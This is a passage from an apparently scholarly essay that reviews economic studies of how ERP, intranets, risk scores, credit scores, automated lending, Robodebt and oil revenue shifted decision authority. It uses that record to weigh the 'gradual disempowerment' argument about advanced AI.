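ERP may not belong with information access, because head office can see the same database and use it to give orders. Tobias Kretschmer and Ferdinand Mahr therefore asked IT managers at 431 German and Polish firms what ERP did for their firms. About three-quarters said it gave top managers more and better information, but only about a third said it helped top managers pass information and orders down faster. Middle managers gained about as much information as top managers. These answers support classing ERP with information access, but they also mean that ERP made head office better informed.

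Plant managers scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on autonomy in firms with ERP than in similar firms without it, and 0.19 lower in firms with an intranet. Given the margins of error, each difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.36. If the scores follow a bell curve, ERP would move a manager from the middle of the ranking to about the 58th percentile. The number of computers per employee made no clear difference, as the model predicts for a tool that makes it easier both to get information and to communicate.

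Workers were about 10 percentage points more likely to have autonomy in firms with CAD/CAM. Plant managers in those firms also had about 28% more people reporting directly to them, as we would expect if workers needed less help. But the records show only about 3% of the firms in the autonomy comparison using CAD/CAM, the equivalent of fewer than 20 firms. That seems low for manufacturers in the 2000s, so the records may have missed many users. Workers had less autonomy in firms with intranets, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero in the main analysis.

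To gauge the size of the effects, Bloom and colleagues supposed that each technology became 60% more common, roughly the gap in computer investment between Europe and the United States at the time. For ERP, this means adoption by another 20% of firms, which would raise plant managers' average autonomy by about 0.04 standard deviations. They call this substantial because the share of employees with degrees would have to grow by 38% to have the same effect. But the same growth in intranets would lower autonomy by 0.04 standard deviations. If both technologies spread together, average autonomy would barely change, although it would rise at some firms and fall at others, depending on their mix of the two.

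### Distance from Walldorf and the price of a data line

Firms may choose technology that suits the way they already work. A head office that lets its plants make their own decisions might buy ERP to keep track of them, and one that prefers to give orders might rent data lines to send them. This would produce the same pattern of results even if neither technology affected who decides.

Bloom and colleagues used two instruments to deal with this. Five IBM engineers founded SAP, the leading seller of ERP, in Walldorf, Germany, in 1972. Nearby firms tended to adopt ERP earlier, so distance from Walldorf can serve as an instrument, as distance from Mainz does in studies of printing. Among 161 firms in continental Europe, a firm 2.7 times as far from Walldorf as another was 24 percentage points less likely to use ERP, and its plant managers scored about 0.45 standard deviations lower on autonomy.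 The implied effect of ERP on autonomy is 0.45 ÷ 0.24, or about 1.9 standard deviations.

That is ten times the plain estimate, and the margin of error runs from about 0.35 to 3.4. An effect of 1.9 would lift a manager from the middle of the ranking to the top 3%, and it is hard to believe that a database has so large an effect. Bloom and colleagues suggest that errors in the data made the plain estimate too small, and that firms with independent plants find ERP harder to introduce because the plants have to agree on a common database. Either could explain some of the gap, but weak instruments also often produce estimates that are far too large.

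Distance from Walldorf predicted whether a firm used SAP's software but not whether it used a rival's, so the instrument seems to capture the spread of SAP. But only about 22 of the 161 firms used SAP, and distance from Walldorf may also affect autonomy in other ways. Northern Italians, for example, live closer to Walldorf than southern Italians and tend to trust one another more. Three of the same economists had found elsewhere that plant managers have more autonomy where trust is higher. Controlling for regional income and population reduces the estimate only slightly, to about 1.7, but does not fully answer this objection.

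For intranets, they used the price of a rented data line, which was high in Poland and low in Sweden, partly because the two countries regulated their telephone companies differently. Polish and Swedish plants differ in many other ways, so the comparison is between industries within each country. Suppose car makers depend heavily on data lines and furniture makers hardly use them. If intranets take decisions away from plant managers, high line prices should help managers at car plants keep their autonomy more than they help managers at furniture plants. The autonomy of car plant managers relative to furniture plant managers should therefore be greater in Poland than in Sweden.

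The estimated effect of −2.8 standard deviations fits this prediction, but its size is even less believable and it is only marginally significant. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that both instruments are weaker than they would like. The instrumental-variable results make it somewhat more likely that software changes who decides, but the plain comparisons are a better guide to the size of the effect.

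A stronger argument for the result is that ERP and intranets had opposite associations with managers' autonomy, even though firms with one were more likely to have the other. If well-run modern firms bought more software of every kind and trusted their managers more, both associations should have been positive.

### Subordinates who don't know and subordinates who don't care

In Garicano's model everyone wants the same thing, and a worker passes a problem up only because she doesn't know the answer. Incentive-based theories, such as Aghion and Tirole's, start from the agency problem. A plant manager may know what would be best for the firm and still hire a friend, so head office has to weigh his better knowledge against the risk that he will act in his own interest.

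Other theories suggest that when plants can easily exchange information, they may settle matters between themselves without going through head office, and that automating routine tasks leaves workers fewer decisions to make.

| Theory | Effect of ERP and CAD/CAM on local autonomy | Effect of intranets on local autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: subordinates lack answers | Increase | Decrease |
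| Incentives: head office learns what only local staff knew | Decrease | Decrease |
| Coordination: plants deal with one another directly | Increase | Increase |
| Automation: software does routine tasks | Decrease | No clear prediction |
| What Bloom and colleagues found | Increase | Decrease |

Only the knowledge-based theory predicts the whole pattern. The coordination theory also fails a separate test, because the effects were no larger in the firms where coordination should matter most, such as multinationals, firms active in several industries and firms with a head office elsewhere.

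The incentive-based theory is harder to rule out, because its predictions depend on the kind of monitoring. Head office can leave decisions to a manager if it can measure his results and reward good ones, but if it can watch how he works, it can tell him what to do. In trucking, where the monitoring was of the second kind, George Baker and Thomas Hubbard found that after on-board computers made it possible to check how carefully people drove, companies owned more of the trucks and drivers owned fewer. If ERP mainly measures results and intranets mainly help head office to watch, the incentive-based theory predicts the same pattern as the knowledge-based theory.

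Bloom and colleagues had no firm view on which kind of monitoring each technology improves. Their estimates hardly changed when they accounted for managers' bonuses and the pay rise that came with promotion. They admit this is a crude test. Bonuses are only one way of rewarding results, and data on bonuses don't capture fear of dismissal.

Mastrorocco and Teso, however, find that in the nineteenth-century American government, faster travel to Washington was associated with more local managers. This contradicts a purely knowledge-based theory, as they emphasise.

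The two findings are compatible if organisations face both problems at once. We can add a cost b to the model, for the damage a subordinate does by pursuing his own interests in each kind of decision he controls. With M = 1, the best choice becomes

z = 1 − (a + b) ÷ (2 × h)

If a = 0.2, b = 0.2 and h = 0.5, z is again 0.6. If a railway brings inspectors who reduce the damage to 0.04, and also lowers the cost of questions, h, to 0.4, then z = 1 − 0.24 ÷ 0.8 = 0.7, and the customs collector decides more. If an intranet halves h from 0.5 to 0.25 but reduces the damage only to 0.15, then z = 1 − 0.35 ÷ 0.5 = 0.3, and the plant manager decides less. Autonomy grows when a technology reduces the cost of leaving decisions to subordinates by a larger proportion than it reduces the cost of referring them upwards.

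This would explain both results if misconduct was a much bigger problem in a custom house in 1850 than in a factory in 2006. That seems likely, since modern firms have auditors, and their head offices could telephone a plant long before intranets existed. But nobody has measured a, b and h in either setting, so the explanation is only plausible. The two studies also measured different things. Mastrorocco and Teso recorded whether an office had a manager, while Bloom and colleagues asked what managers could decide.

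A better test would compare jobs within one organisation. If knowledge is the main constraint, a new communication line should take decisions away mainly from the people who face the most unfamiliar problems. If incentives are the main constraint, the effect of the line should depend mainly on how easily people can hide what they do.

### When head office gets the information

*Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, a survey of research on this family of models by Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, reports that early empirical work had confirmed many of the main implications. Later software has complicated the claim that better information moves decisions down the hierarchy. Predictive analytics uses past data to forecast events such as machine failures or changes in demand. *Predictive analytics and centralization of authority* (Labro, Lang and Omartian, 2023) used confidential census data on more than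 25,000 American factories and found that those making more use of predictive analytics left fewer decisions to local managers. Head office also had more control over what data these factories gathered, and the factories spent less on managers' pay.

This sample is about 25 times as large as the one Bloom and colleagues used, but the result is a correlation, and head offices that prefer to keep control may also be more inclined to use forecasts. An earlier version of the study, *Predictive Analytics and Organizational Architecture*, compares 2010 with 2015, a period when use of these methods was growing quickly.

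In the model, the effect of information such as forecasts depends on who gets it. If only head office can use the forecasts, they make head office's time more productive, which lowers M. Halving M in the original example gives z = 1 − 0.4 ÷ (2 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.2, the same as halving the cost of asking. A database that plant managers can search for themselves may therefore give them more decisions, while a forecasting system that only head office can use takes decisions away from them.

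The incentive-based theory can explain the result too. Labro and colleagues found that factories using more predictive analytics had more accurate performance targets, and tied bonuses, promotions and dismissals more closely to measured performance. Managers at these factories had less freedom, although better measurement of results might have led head office to give them more. Perhaps head office needs a manager's judgment less when it can forecast what the factory ought to produce.

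Software for managing staff could also either reduce or increase local managers' control over decisions, as *HR analytics* (Lehmann 2026), a study of Swiss organisations, explains. The software may give head office information that only the local manager used to have, or even take over the decision. But it may also give the local manager new information and, by exposing misconduct, make it safer to let him act on it. Designers and executives largely choose which happens, because they decide who can see the data and whether a recommendation is binding.

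### What autonomy at work leaves out

Bloom and colleagues asked who could hire a shop-floor worker or launch a product. Their autonomy score leaves out the decisions that matter most for gradual disempowerment, which are who can close the plant, decide what to do with its profits or lobby the government. A plant manager with the highest possible score may have no say in any of these. The workers in the study controlled at most their tasks and their pace, and they controlled both in fewer than one firm in ten.

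In the model, workers have autonomy only because it saves the firm money. When workers can more easily ask managers what to do, the firm takes the decisions back. Legal rights don't depend on this saving. German law, for example, reserves seats on the supervisory boards of large companies for employees' representatives, and head office can't withdraw those seats when it buys a better forecasting system. A study of real authority inside firms would show what such seats achieve in practice, but it should also record who has the formal right to decide.

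Autonomy and pay can also change separately. *Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2005) uses the same kind of model to determine wages as well as who asks whom for help. In the model, easier communication lets the most knowledgeable people direct larger teams, which raises their incomes. Money gives people influence outside the firm, through what they can buy, fund or refuse to do, so a change in the distribution of income may matter more to society than a change in who sets the pace of an assembly line.

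Surveys inside firms also miss changes in the number of independent firms. Bloom and colleagues found that firms with ERP were more likely to own several plants, as they had predicted, because managers who can solve their own problems leave head office with time to run more plants. Firms with many plants may have more use for ERP, so the software did not necessarily help them grow. But if it did, it could have dispersed decisions within firms while concentrating control of the economy. Suppose a chain buys ten bakeries that each had their own owner, and lets each manager hire staff and choose what to bake. The managers would score well for autonomy, but the chain's board would now decide whether each bakery stayed open, a decision the ten owners used to make separately.

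## Earlier cases in which people became less necessary

Printing, radio and the telegraph are poor tests of the dependence premise because rulers and employers went on needing people throughout. Cases in which people became less necessary are a better test. Some organisations began using a score or formula for part of a judgment that a recruiter, judge or loan officer used to make. Some governments earned so much from oil that they no longer needed much money from their citizens.

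A tool can amplify the judgment of a person who still has to decide, or replace it so that nobody has to. Many scoring systems fall between the two, because they make recommendations that a person may overrule. How often people overrule them is a fairly direct sign of who has real authority, so studies of these systems come closer to measuring decision power than most studies of printing or broadcasting do.

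### Recruiters and judges who could overrule a score

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired people for simple service work, similar to data entry or answering calls. Half of the workers who left had stayed 99 days or less, even though the firms had paid for weeks of training. A testing company gave applicants an online questionnaire and rated 48% of them green (the most promising), 32% yellow and 20% red. Recruiters saw the colours but could hire anyone they liked. The firms introduced the test at different sites at different times, and it led new workers to stay about 25% longer.

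Recruiters often hired applicants over others with better colours. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception each time an applicant was passed over for someone with a worse colour, and divided the total by the largest number possible. Suppose six green and four yellow applicants compete for three jobs, and the recruiter hires two greens and one yellow. That makes four exceptions, because four greens were passed over for the one yellow. If she had hired three yellows, she would have passed over six greens for each of them, making 18. Her exception rate is 4 ÷ 18, or 22%, which was also the average in the study. In this example, a recruiter who chose at random would average about 31%, so a rate of 22% suggests considerable independence. But some of the greens counted as passed over had probably turned down an offer, which the data don't show.

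Overruling the test did not help the firms. When one recruiter's exception rate was a standard deviation higher than another's at the same site, her hires stayed in the job for about 6% less time and were no more productive. When recruiters passed over a green applicant for a red one but hired the green applicant later, the green applicant stayed about 14% longer than the red one. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that recruiters were often biased or mistaken, and suggest that firms may want to limit their discretion. They add that this could demoralise recruiters, and that a recruiter's own impressions may be more valuable in skilled jobs.

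The recruiters kept their authority during the study, and the test's designers gained influence only when recruiters followed the test. Head office gained a standard for checking each recruiter's choices, which gave it a reason to take the decision away from recruiters, whether or not it ever did.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found a similar pattern among bail judges in a large eastern US city. The city's algorithm predicted whether a defendant would miss court or commit a new offence if released before trial. Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them miss court or reoffend. If only 10 would have done so had the judge released the 70 with the lowest risk scores, the judge's overrides added two cases. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done, so Angelova and colleagues estimated it from similar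 defendants who happened to come before more lenient judges.

On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. The one in ten who did better were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they also gave more weight to mental health, drug use and defendants' finances, which the algorithm did not consider. If the city made the scores binding, it would prevent the other judges' mistakes but lose these judges' useful knowledge.

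Both studies measure how strong the case for replacing people is, not whether anyone replaces them. A firm whose recruiters choose badly has higher costs than its rivals, so competition gives it a reason to replace them. A court has no rivals, and its judges can keep overruling an accurate score for as long as the law allows.

### How a recommendation shifts the blame

Kentucky judges had long been able to see a risk score for each defendant. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* describes the version in use from March 2011, in which 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation that judges not demand money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk. The scores stayed the same, so better predictions could not explain any effect of the recommendation.

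In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) compared the change in bail decisions for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, who got a recommendation against money bail, with the change for high-risk defendants, who did not. Decisions without money bail rose by about 50%. The law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which they had previously used in about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, Albright attributes an increase of 30–40% in borderline cases to the recommendation itself. Decisions without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points even for defendants with minor charges and no risk factors, whose low risk was already obvious.

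The likely explanation is blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the public may blame the judge. If the judge followed an official recommendation, part of the blame falls on whoever designed it. The designers therefore gained some real authority over bail, although the judges kept all the formal authority. If the designers had set the upper limit of moderate risk at 10 points instead of 13, defendants with 11 to 13 points would have lost the recommendation for leniency without anyone learning anything new about them.

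The designers' influence had limits. In 2018 Megan Stevenson, a legal scholar and economist who studied the same law, found that it only slightly increased the share of defendants released before trial, and that judges gradually returned to their old habits. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little effect on incarceration, and that judges varied widely. These findings are compatible with Albright's, because many defendants who avoided money bail would have paid it and gone home anyway. Albright also measured the change relative to high-risk defendants, so if judges became stricter with that group after the law, the estimate would overstate how lenient they became with everyone else.

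### Credit scores that gave junior staff more decisions

A score can also make a senior person less necessary. BancaMia, a Colombian bank, makes small loans to businesses without audited accounts. A loan officer might estimate a restaurant's sales by counting the tables served at lunchtime and multiplying by the price of a meal. A committee of the loan officer, the branch manager and one or two specialists then decides on the loan. If they can't agree, they either send the officer to collect more information or refer the application to a regional manager, who earns at least four times as much as a loan officer.

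Paravisini and Schoar (2015), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, ran a four-month randomised trial in eight bank branches, where committees saw a credit score for only some applications. Without a score, committees failed to reach a decision on 11% of applications. A score reduced this by 4.6 percentage points and roughly halved the share of applications sent to a regional manager. That share directly measures who decided, so its fall means that decisions moved down the hierarchy.

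The score contained little that the committees didn't know, since the bank calculated it from information that the loan officers had gathered. To find out why it mattered, Paravisini and Schoar asked some committees for a provisional decision just before they saw the score. About three-quarters of the improvement was already present in these provisional decisions, and the committees almost never changed them after seeing the score. Knowing that a score was coming seems to have made the committees work harder, or feel more confident that they could defend their decision if the borrower defaulted. As in Kentucky, the score affected people partly by changing what others might think of their decisions.

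The trial fits the model of firms in which workers decide more when information becomes easier to use. It also gives limited support to prediction (b), that people lose decision power when a tool makes them less necessary, because the regional managers had fewer decisions to make. But they still supervised 15 to 80 offices each, and many may have been glad to read fewer applications. Losing one kind of decision is a very small part of what people fear from gradual disempowerment.

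### A lender that replaced its loan officers and then hired new ones

A small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, went further. Loan officers made its lending decisions until 2020, but from 2021 to mid-2023 an AI system assessed every application without human intervention. The company then brought loan officers back to make the final decision after seeing the system's recommendation. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give two reasons in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*. A regulator had capped the interest the company could charge, so it could no longer charge doubtful borrowers a high enough rate to cover the risk. Tougher competition also pushed it towards a wider range of customers, for whom facts that are hard to put into a database probably matter more.

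Chen and colleagues examined 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024 and estimated an average profit of 13,153 yuan per loan under the officers' decisions, compared with 12,109 yuan under the AI system's recommendations. The officers did better when they used information such as whether a borrower's family would help. They did worse when they came from the same town as the borrower, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and at busy times of day. Their changes to the AI system's recommendations reduced the profit in about 43% of cases.

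The comparison by Chen and colleagues assumes that a borrower would have been just as likely to default on the AI system's terms, though the company never made those loans. The officers approved credit lines about 27% larger on average and charged lower interest, and the difference in loan size accounts for most of the variation in profit. If larger debts make default more likely, the assumption is wrong, although very few borrowers defaulted. The officers may still be worth employing, but the average gain of about 9% is fragile because it depends on this assumption.

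The case is encouraging in one way, because the company could reverse full automation when it stopped suiting the business. But when the company needed human judgment again, the loan officers it hired in 2023 came from other financial institutions, and the officers who had lost their role in lending decisions did not get it back. The new officers had formal authority over each loan, but senior management decided when to automate, when to stop and whom to hire. In July 2024 management also began to judge the new officers by how many of their loans went bad.

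### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme replaced officials' judgment, and the people affected could not switch to another provider. The Department of Human Services used it to recover money it believed it had overpaid to people on benefits. According to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the department devised the scheme, and the Minister for Social Services proposed it as a budget measure in 2015.

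Robodebt relied on "income averaging". Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures often covered a whole year. Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job, claims benefits and truthfully reports no income. Her $13,000 for the year averages $500 over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden $500 a fortnight while on benefits. Officials had previously checked such mismatches, for example by asking an employer for pay records. Under Robodebt, the department sent people a notice and left them to prove that the average was wrong.

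The robodebt scheme used no advanced technology, and people chose to trust averaged income. Ministers and senior officials gained authority because they could apply one rule to hundreds of thousands of people without junior officials who might have noticed the mistake. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports a total of $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019.

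Public criticism was intense by the end of 2016, but the government continued the scheme for almost three more years. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases during this time. Each ruling settled only one person's debt, and the department kept using the method on everyone else. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had raised against Deanna Amato based on averaging was not valid. It stopped raising debts solely on that basis, and later agreed to refund what people had paid. In 2023 the Royal Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", in a passage that Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry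 into robodebt scheme* reports that the commission made 57 recommendations, including one for a body with the power to monitor automated decisions.

This is fairly good evidence against prediction (d), that societies fail to correct the drift. The people who received the notices had almost nothing to withhold from the government, which was taking money from them. They won because the law gave them rights that did not depend on whether anyone needed their work. This suggests that explicit control can protect people even when the government does not depend on them.

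A defender of the premise could reply that many of the victims did have jobs, since averaging mainly produced false debts for people whose earnings rose and fell. They also had help from lawyers, journalists and relatives whose work the country needed. A judge could check the averaging by hand, and the government could return to a lawful way of assessing benefits. Even under these favourable conditions, the correction took more than four years and came too late for some families. The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

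### Governments that live on oil

Oil revenue can replace taxes, one of the main things a government needs from its citizens, whereas scores and formulas replace particular judgments. A government with enough oil can keep taxes low, buy support with jobs and subsidies, and pay for a large security force. If the dependence premise is right, oil wealth should hinder democracy.

Many studies have linked oil wealth to less democratic government. In an influential one, the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But Ross accepts in a later review, *Politics of the resource curse*, that some of the field's definitions of natural resources are problematic. For example, oil's share of the economy can be high simply because a country has few other industries. If a dictator frightens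 away every business except the oil companies, the dictatorship will have made the country more dependent on oil.

*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) challenged the whole finding. Its main criticism was that countries differ in lasting ways that affect both oil and politics. Suppose one country has oil but was just as autocratic before anyone drilled a well, while another has no oil and has been democratic for a century. Comparing the two will associate oil with autocracy, even though oil did not make the first country more autocratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore collected data going back to 1800 and compared each country with itself over time. In a 2008 draft, they reported that dependence on oil and minerals was not associated with the undermining of democracy or with less complete transitions to it.

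Andersen and Ross replied that a study covering two centuries can hide an effect that began late. Until the 1970s, foreign companies controlled much of the oil in developing countries and kept a large share of the profits. Governments then nationalised the industry or took a much larger share, just as prices soared. Andersen and Ross argue that oil has made transitions to democracy less likely since then. Suppose a country produces oil for a hundred years, and in only the last thirty years the oil lowers its score on a 100-point scale of democracy by 10 points. The average effect over the century is 10 × 30 ÷ 100, or 3 points, which would be hard to distinguish from zero in noisy data.

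Their explanation fits the dependence premise well, because oil makes a government less dependent on taxpayers only once the government receives the money. There are still reasons for doubt. Choosing a turning point after seeing the data makes it easier to find an effect, although the nationalisations give this one an independent justification. The period also includes the wave of new democracies in Latin America and Eastern Europe. Most of the Eastern European countries had little oil, but they became democratic largely because Soviet power collapsed, which had little to do with how they raised revenue. Both sides also measure democracy with indices that record elections and legal limits on rulers better than they record who holds power in practice.

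On balance, the evidence since the 1970s gives the premise modest support. Suppose this finding was 60% likely if the gradual disempowerment argument is right and 45% likely if it is wrong. Someone who started with 20% confidence in the argument should then raise it to 25%, which is (0.6 × 0.2) ÷ (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.8). These likelihoods are illustrative, but a larger change would be hard to justify while the dispute continues.

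Some Gulf monarchies need their citizens less than other oil states do. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, oil and gas fund most state spending, and foreign workers greatly outnumber citizens and do most of the work. The citizens have little power to choose or remove their rulers, as the premise predicts. But they receive generous public services and well-paid government jobs, so losing political leverage has not made them poor. The foreign workers have even less say than the citizens, although the economy could not function without them. A ruler may treat people well for reasons other than needing their labour, such as family ties, religion or fear of a revolt.

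Norway shows that oil does not have to weaken a democracy. It had been democratic for decades when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained so. But Norway also kept taxing its citizens heavily and saved much of the oil money in a public fund, so its government never stopped depending on them. Norway is therefore better evidence that voters can keep a state dependent on them than that they would keep their influence if the state stopped needing them.

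### Where people were still needed

| Case | What became less necessary | Who gained authority | Where people were still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job tests | Recruiters' impressions | The test's designers, but only where recruiters followed it | Interviews, and the jobs themselves |
| Kentucky's bail recommendations | Judges' own view of whom to release | The designers of the rule, in borderline cases | Every final decision |
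| Colombian credit scores | Regional managers' time | Branch committees | Gathering facts and deciding |
| Chinese lender, 2021–2023 | Loan officers | Senior management | Serving customers and collecting debts |
| Robodebt | Officials who checked debts | Ministers and senior officials | Courts, legal services and most paid work |
| Oil states | Citizens' taxes | Rulers, if Andersen and Ross are right | Armies, police and administration |

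Wide replacement of people by AI would resemble these cases in some respects. Employers and governments adopted the tools to save money or time. When a tool made the decision alone, authority went to whoever could set the rule or switch it off. People who could overrule a tool often did so for years, even when their own judgment was worse. Competition and cost did not remove human discretion as quickly or as completely as one would expect from a simple version of the disempowerment argument.

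These cases differ greatly from gradual disempowerment because each left so much else unchanged. A loan officer who lost her job to the Chinese lender's AI system could look for similar work at a bank that still employed people. An Australian on benefits could turn to a lawyer, and a judge whose risk estimates became redundant remained a judge. None of these studies followed the people who no longer made the decisions to see whether they also lost pay, allies or a say in how their organisation was run. Such a study would test prediction (b) much better, since a person can give up one decision and keep every other source of influence.

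The losses may also not simply add up. Suppose a group has influence through its labour, its taxes and its votes. If it loses the influence from its labour, it can use its taxes and votes to win compensation, and a researcher will find that little has changed. If it then loses the influence from its taxes, it has only its votes to protect its interests. Losing all three at once could do far more than three times the harm of losing one, and past cases mostly involve the loss of one.

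## Whether advanced AI breaks with the record

Most of the tools in the record copied, carried or sorted information, and a person then decided what to do with it. Advanced AI can also weigh the information and act on it. For example, it can compare suppliers' offers, judge which one suits the business, place the order and pay. If all of a firm's buyers were away for a week, an AI purchasing system would go on buying, while offers sent by telegraph would go unanswered until the buyers returned.

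Some earlier tools, such as risk scores for defendants and the Chinese lender's automated loan system, could substitute for some human judgment, but each handled only one kind of decision. One general-purpose AI model can assess loans, screen job applicants and draft regulations. This breadth is the proposed break with the record. If AI can substitute for judgment in most kinds of work at about the same time, people who lose one role may not find another.

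This claim needs evidence that AI can do the work and that decision power moves when it does.

### The case for AI as an ordinary tool

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put the opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish AI methods, the applications that companies build from them, and the adoption of those applications, and expect each to move at a different speed. A laboratory can release a better model within months, but a hospital that wants to use it has to change its procedures, retrain its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the large economic and social effects to take decades. They also expect people and organisations to keep control, and more of human work to consist of controlling AI.

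Much of the record supports their emphasis on institutions. The same German radio transmitters helped a democracy and then a dictatorship, and printers produced more argument in cities where they had competitors. If AI follows this pattern, laws and organisations will largely determine who gains from it.

Slow adoption is a weaker argument against gradual disempowerment than it may appear, because Kulveit and colleagues themselves describe a slow process. Adoption could take forty years and still end with AI replacing human judgment. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens makes the related objection that a gradual impact would not show that AI resembles past technologies.

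The claim about control matters more. Suppose the people overseeing an AI system know enough to judge 5% of its decisions, and the system finds a workable answer in 90% of cases. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the system would settle 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86%, of cases, even though the overseers could legally overrule any of its decisions. So even if controlling AI became the most common job in the world, most of the people doing it could have very little real authority.

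Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that organisations won't run this way for long, because unchecked errors are expensive and courts and insurers will demand better oversight. They may be right. The disagreement is then about how much well-informed checking organisations will keep doing when a competitor can save money by doing less, which nobody can determine from the history of printing.

### When head office knows what the local manager knows

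Economists have begun to model where decisions would be made if AI were advanced. In 1945 Friedrich Hayek argued that central planning fails because the knowledge it needs is scattered among people on the spot, who often can't put it into words. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask what happens to this argument if AI can write that knowledge down.

Their model has a head office and two local managers, who might each run a café in a chain. Each can put in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. They divide the proceeds according to what each contributes to the possible partnerships among them. A manager who owns her café can fall back on it if she quarrels with head office, so she expects to keep more of what her effort earns and works harder. But a head office that owns both cafés can coordinate them.

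Two numbers determine which arrangement is better. The coordination multiplier, λ, measures how much more a manager's effort is worth when head office directs both cafés together. The autonomy share, α, is the fraction of its value her effort keeps when she works alone. Suppose an extra hour of effort is worth $12 when head office works with her café only. If α is 0.2, that hour is worth $2.40 when she works alone.

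The shares in the model give the manager a sixth of the first kind of value and half of the second. If she owns the café, these parts of her reward come to 12 ÷ 6 + 2.40 ÷ 2 = $3.20. If head office owns both cafés, she has nothing to fall back on, and the reward is 12λ ÷ 6. Central ownership motivates her more once λ exceeds 1.6, and in general when

λ > 1 + 3α

The rest of her reward is the same either way. Head office also has at least as much reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so central ownership can be better even if λ is somewhat lower.

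Now suppose, as Hayek did, that a manager can't pass on what she knows. Without the second manager's knowledge, head office gets no coordination gain from owning the second café. The first manager's reward is $2 under central ownership and $3.20 if she owns her café, so she should own it. If AI can turn sales records, conversations and camera footage into a usable account of what both managers know, head office can have both the knowledge and the ovens, and the condition above applies again.

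Head office also has to be able to process what it receives. With N cafés, of which it can handle only K, the condition becomes

λ > (N ÷ K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) ÷ (N − 1))

In a chain of 100 cafés with α still at 0.2, where head office can handle 20 cafés, coordination has to make effort about six times as valuable before central ownership is sure to be better. If AI lets head office handle 80, coordination only has to make effort about 1.5 times as valuable.

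Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers. They also describe forces that work against centralisation. Some knowledge may be hard to record, particularly about rare situations. Signals take time to travel, so a Mars rover has to make decisions on board. Laws may require a human decision, and people may want a human judge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect most of these exceptions to shrink as AI improves, though in the published abstract they say only that powerful AI "can shift" control towards the centre.

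Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes mostly from before modern AI. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder, Debbi Fields, said that "the manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan". This is direct evidence about who makes decisions, but it covers only one company. They also report that the four largest firms' share of American retailing rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%. Computers probably contributed, but so did suburban superstores and cheap imports, and a firm's share of sales doesn't show who makes its decisions.

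### AI that acts and AI that advises

Ide and Talamàs (2024) reach more varied results in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*. They start from Garicano's model, in which workers pass on the problems they can't solve, and add AI agents, each of which does the work of one person.

People in the model differ in knowledge, z, on a scale from 0 to 1, and someone with z = 0.3 can solve 30% of problems. Less knowledgeable people become workers, who try each problem first, and more knowledgeable people become "solvers", who help when a worker is stuck. If each request takes a fraction h of a solver's time, one solver can support 1 ÷ (h × (1 − z)) workers with knowledge z. More knowledgeable workers ask for help less often, so a solver can support more of them. Ide and Talamàs call a firm more decentralised when its solver supports more workers, because those workers must be solving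 more problems on their own.

In the paper's model, all AI agents have the same knowledge. An autonomous agent can be a worker or a solver, while a non-autonomous agent can only advise. AI is "basic" if it has about as much knowledge as the people who were workers before it arrived, and "advanced" if it has as much as the solvers. The illustration sets h at 0.5 and spreads knowledge evenly across the population. We can work out from the paper's formulas how far decentralisation goes.

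| Case | Problems the best workers solve alone | Most workers per solver | Firms with a solver, per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 76% | 8.5 | 24 |
| Basic autonomous AI (z = 0.425) | 42.5% | 3.5 | 47 |
| Advanced autonomous AI (z = 0.85) | 85% | 13.3 | 29 |

Basic AI provides a large supply of cheap but mediocre workers that need a lot of help. The best human workers therefore become solvers, who provide that help, and firms become smaller and less decentralised. Advanced AI provides cheap help, so the weakest human solvers go back to routine work, and firms become larger and more decentralised.

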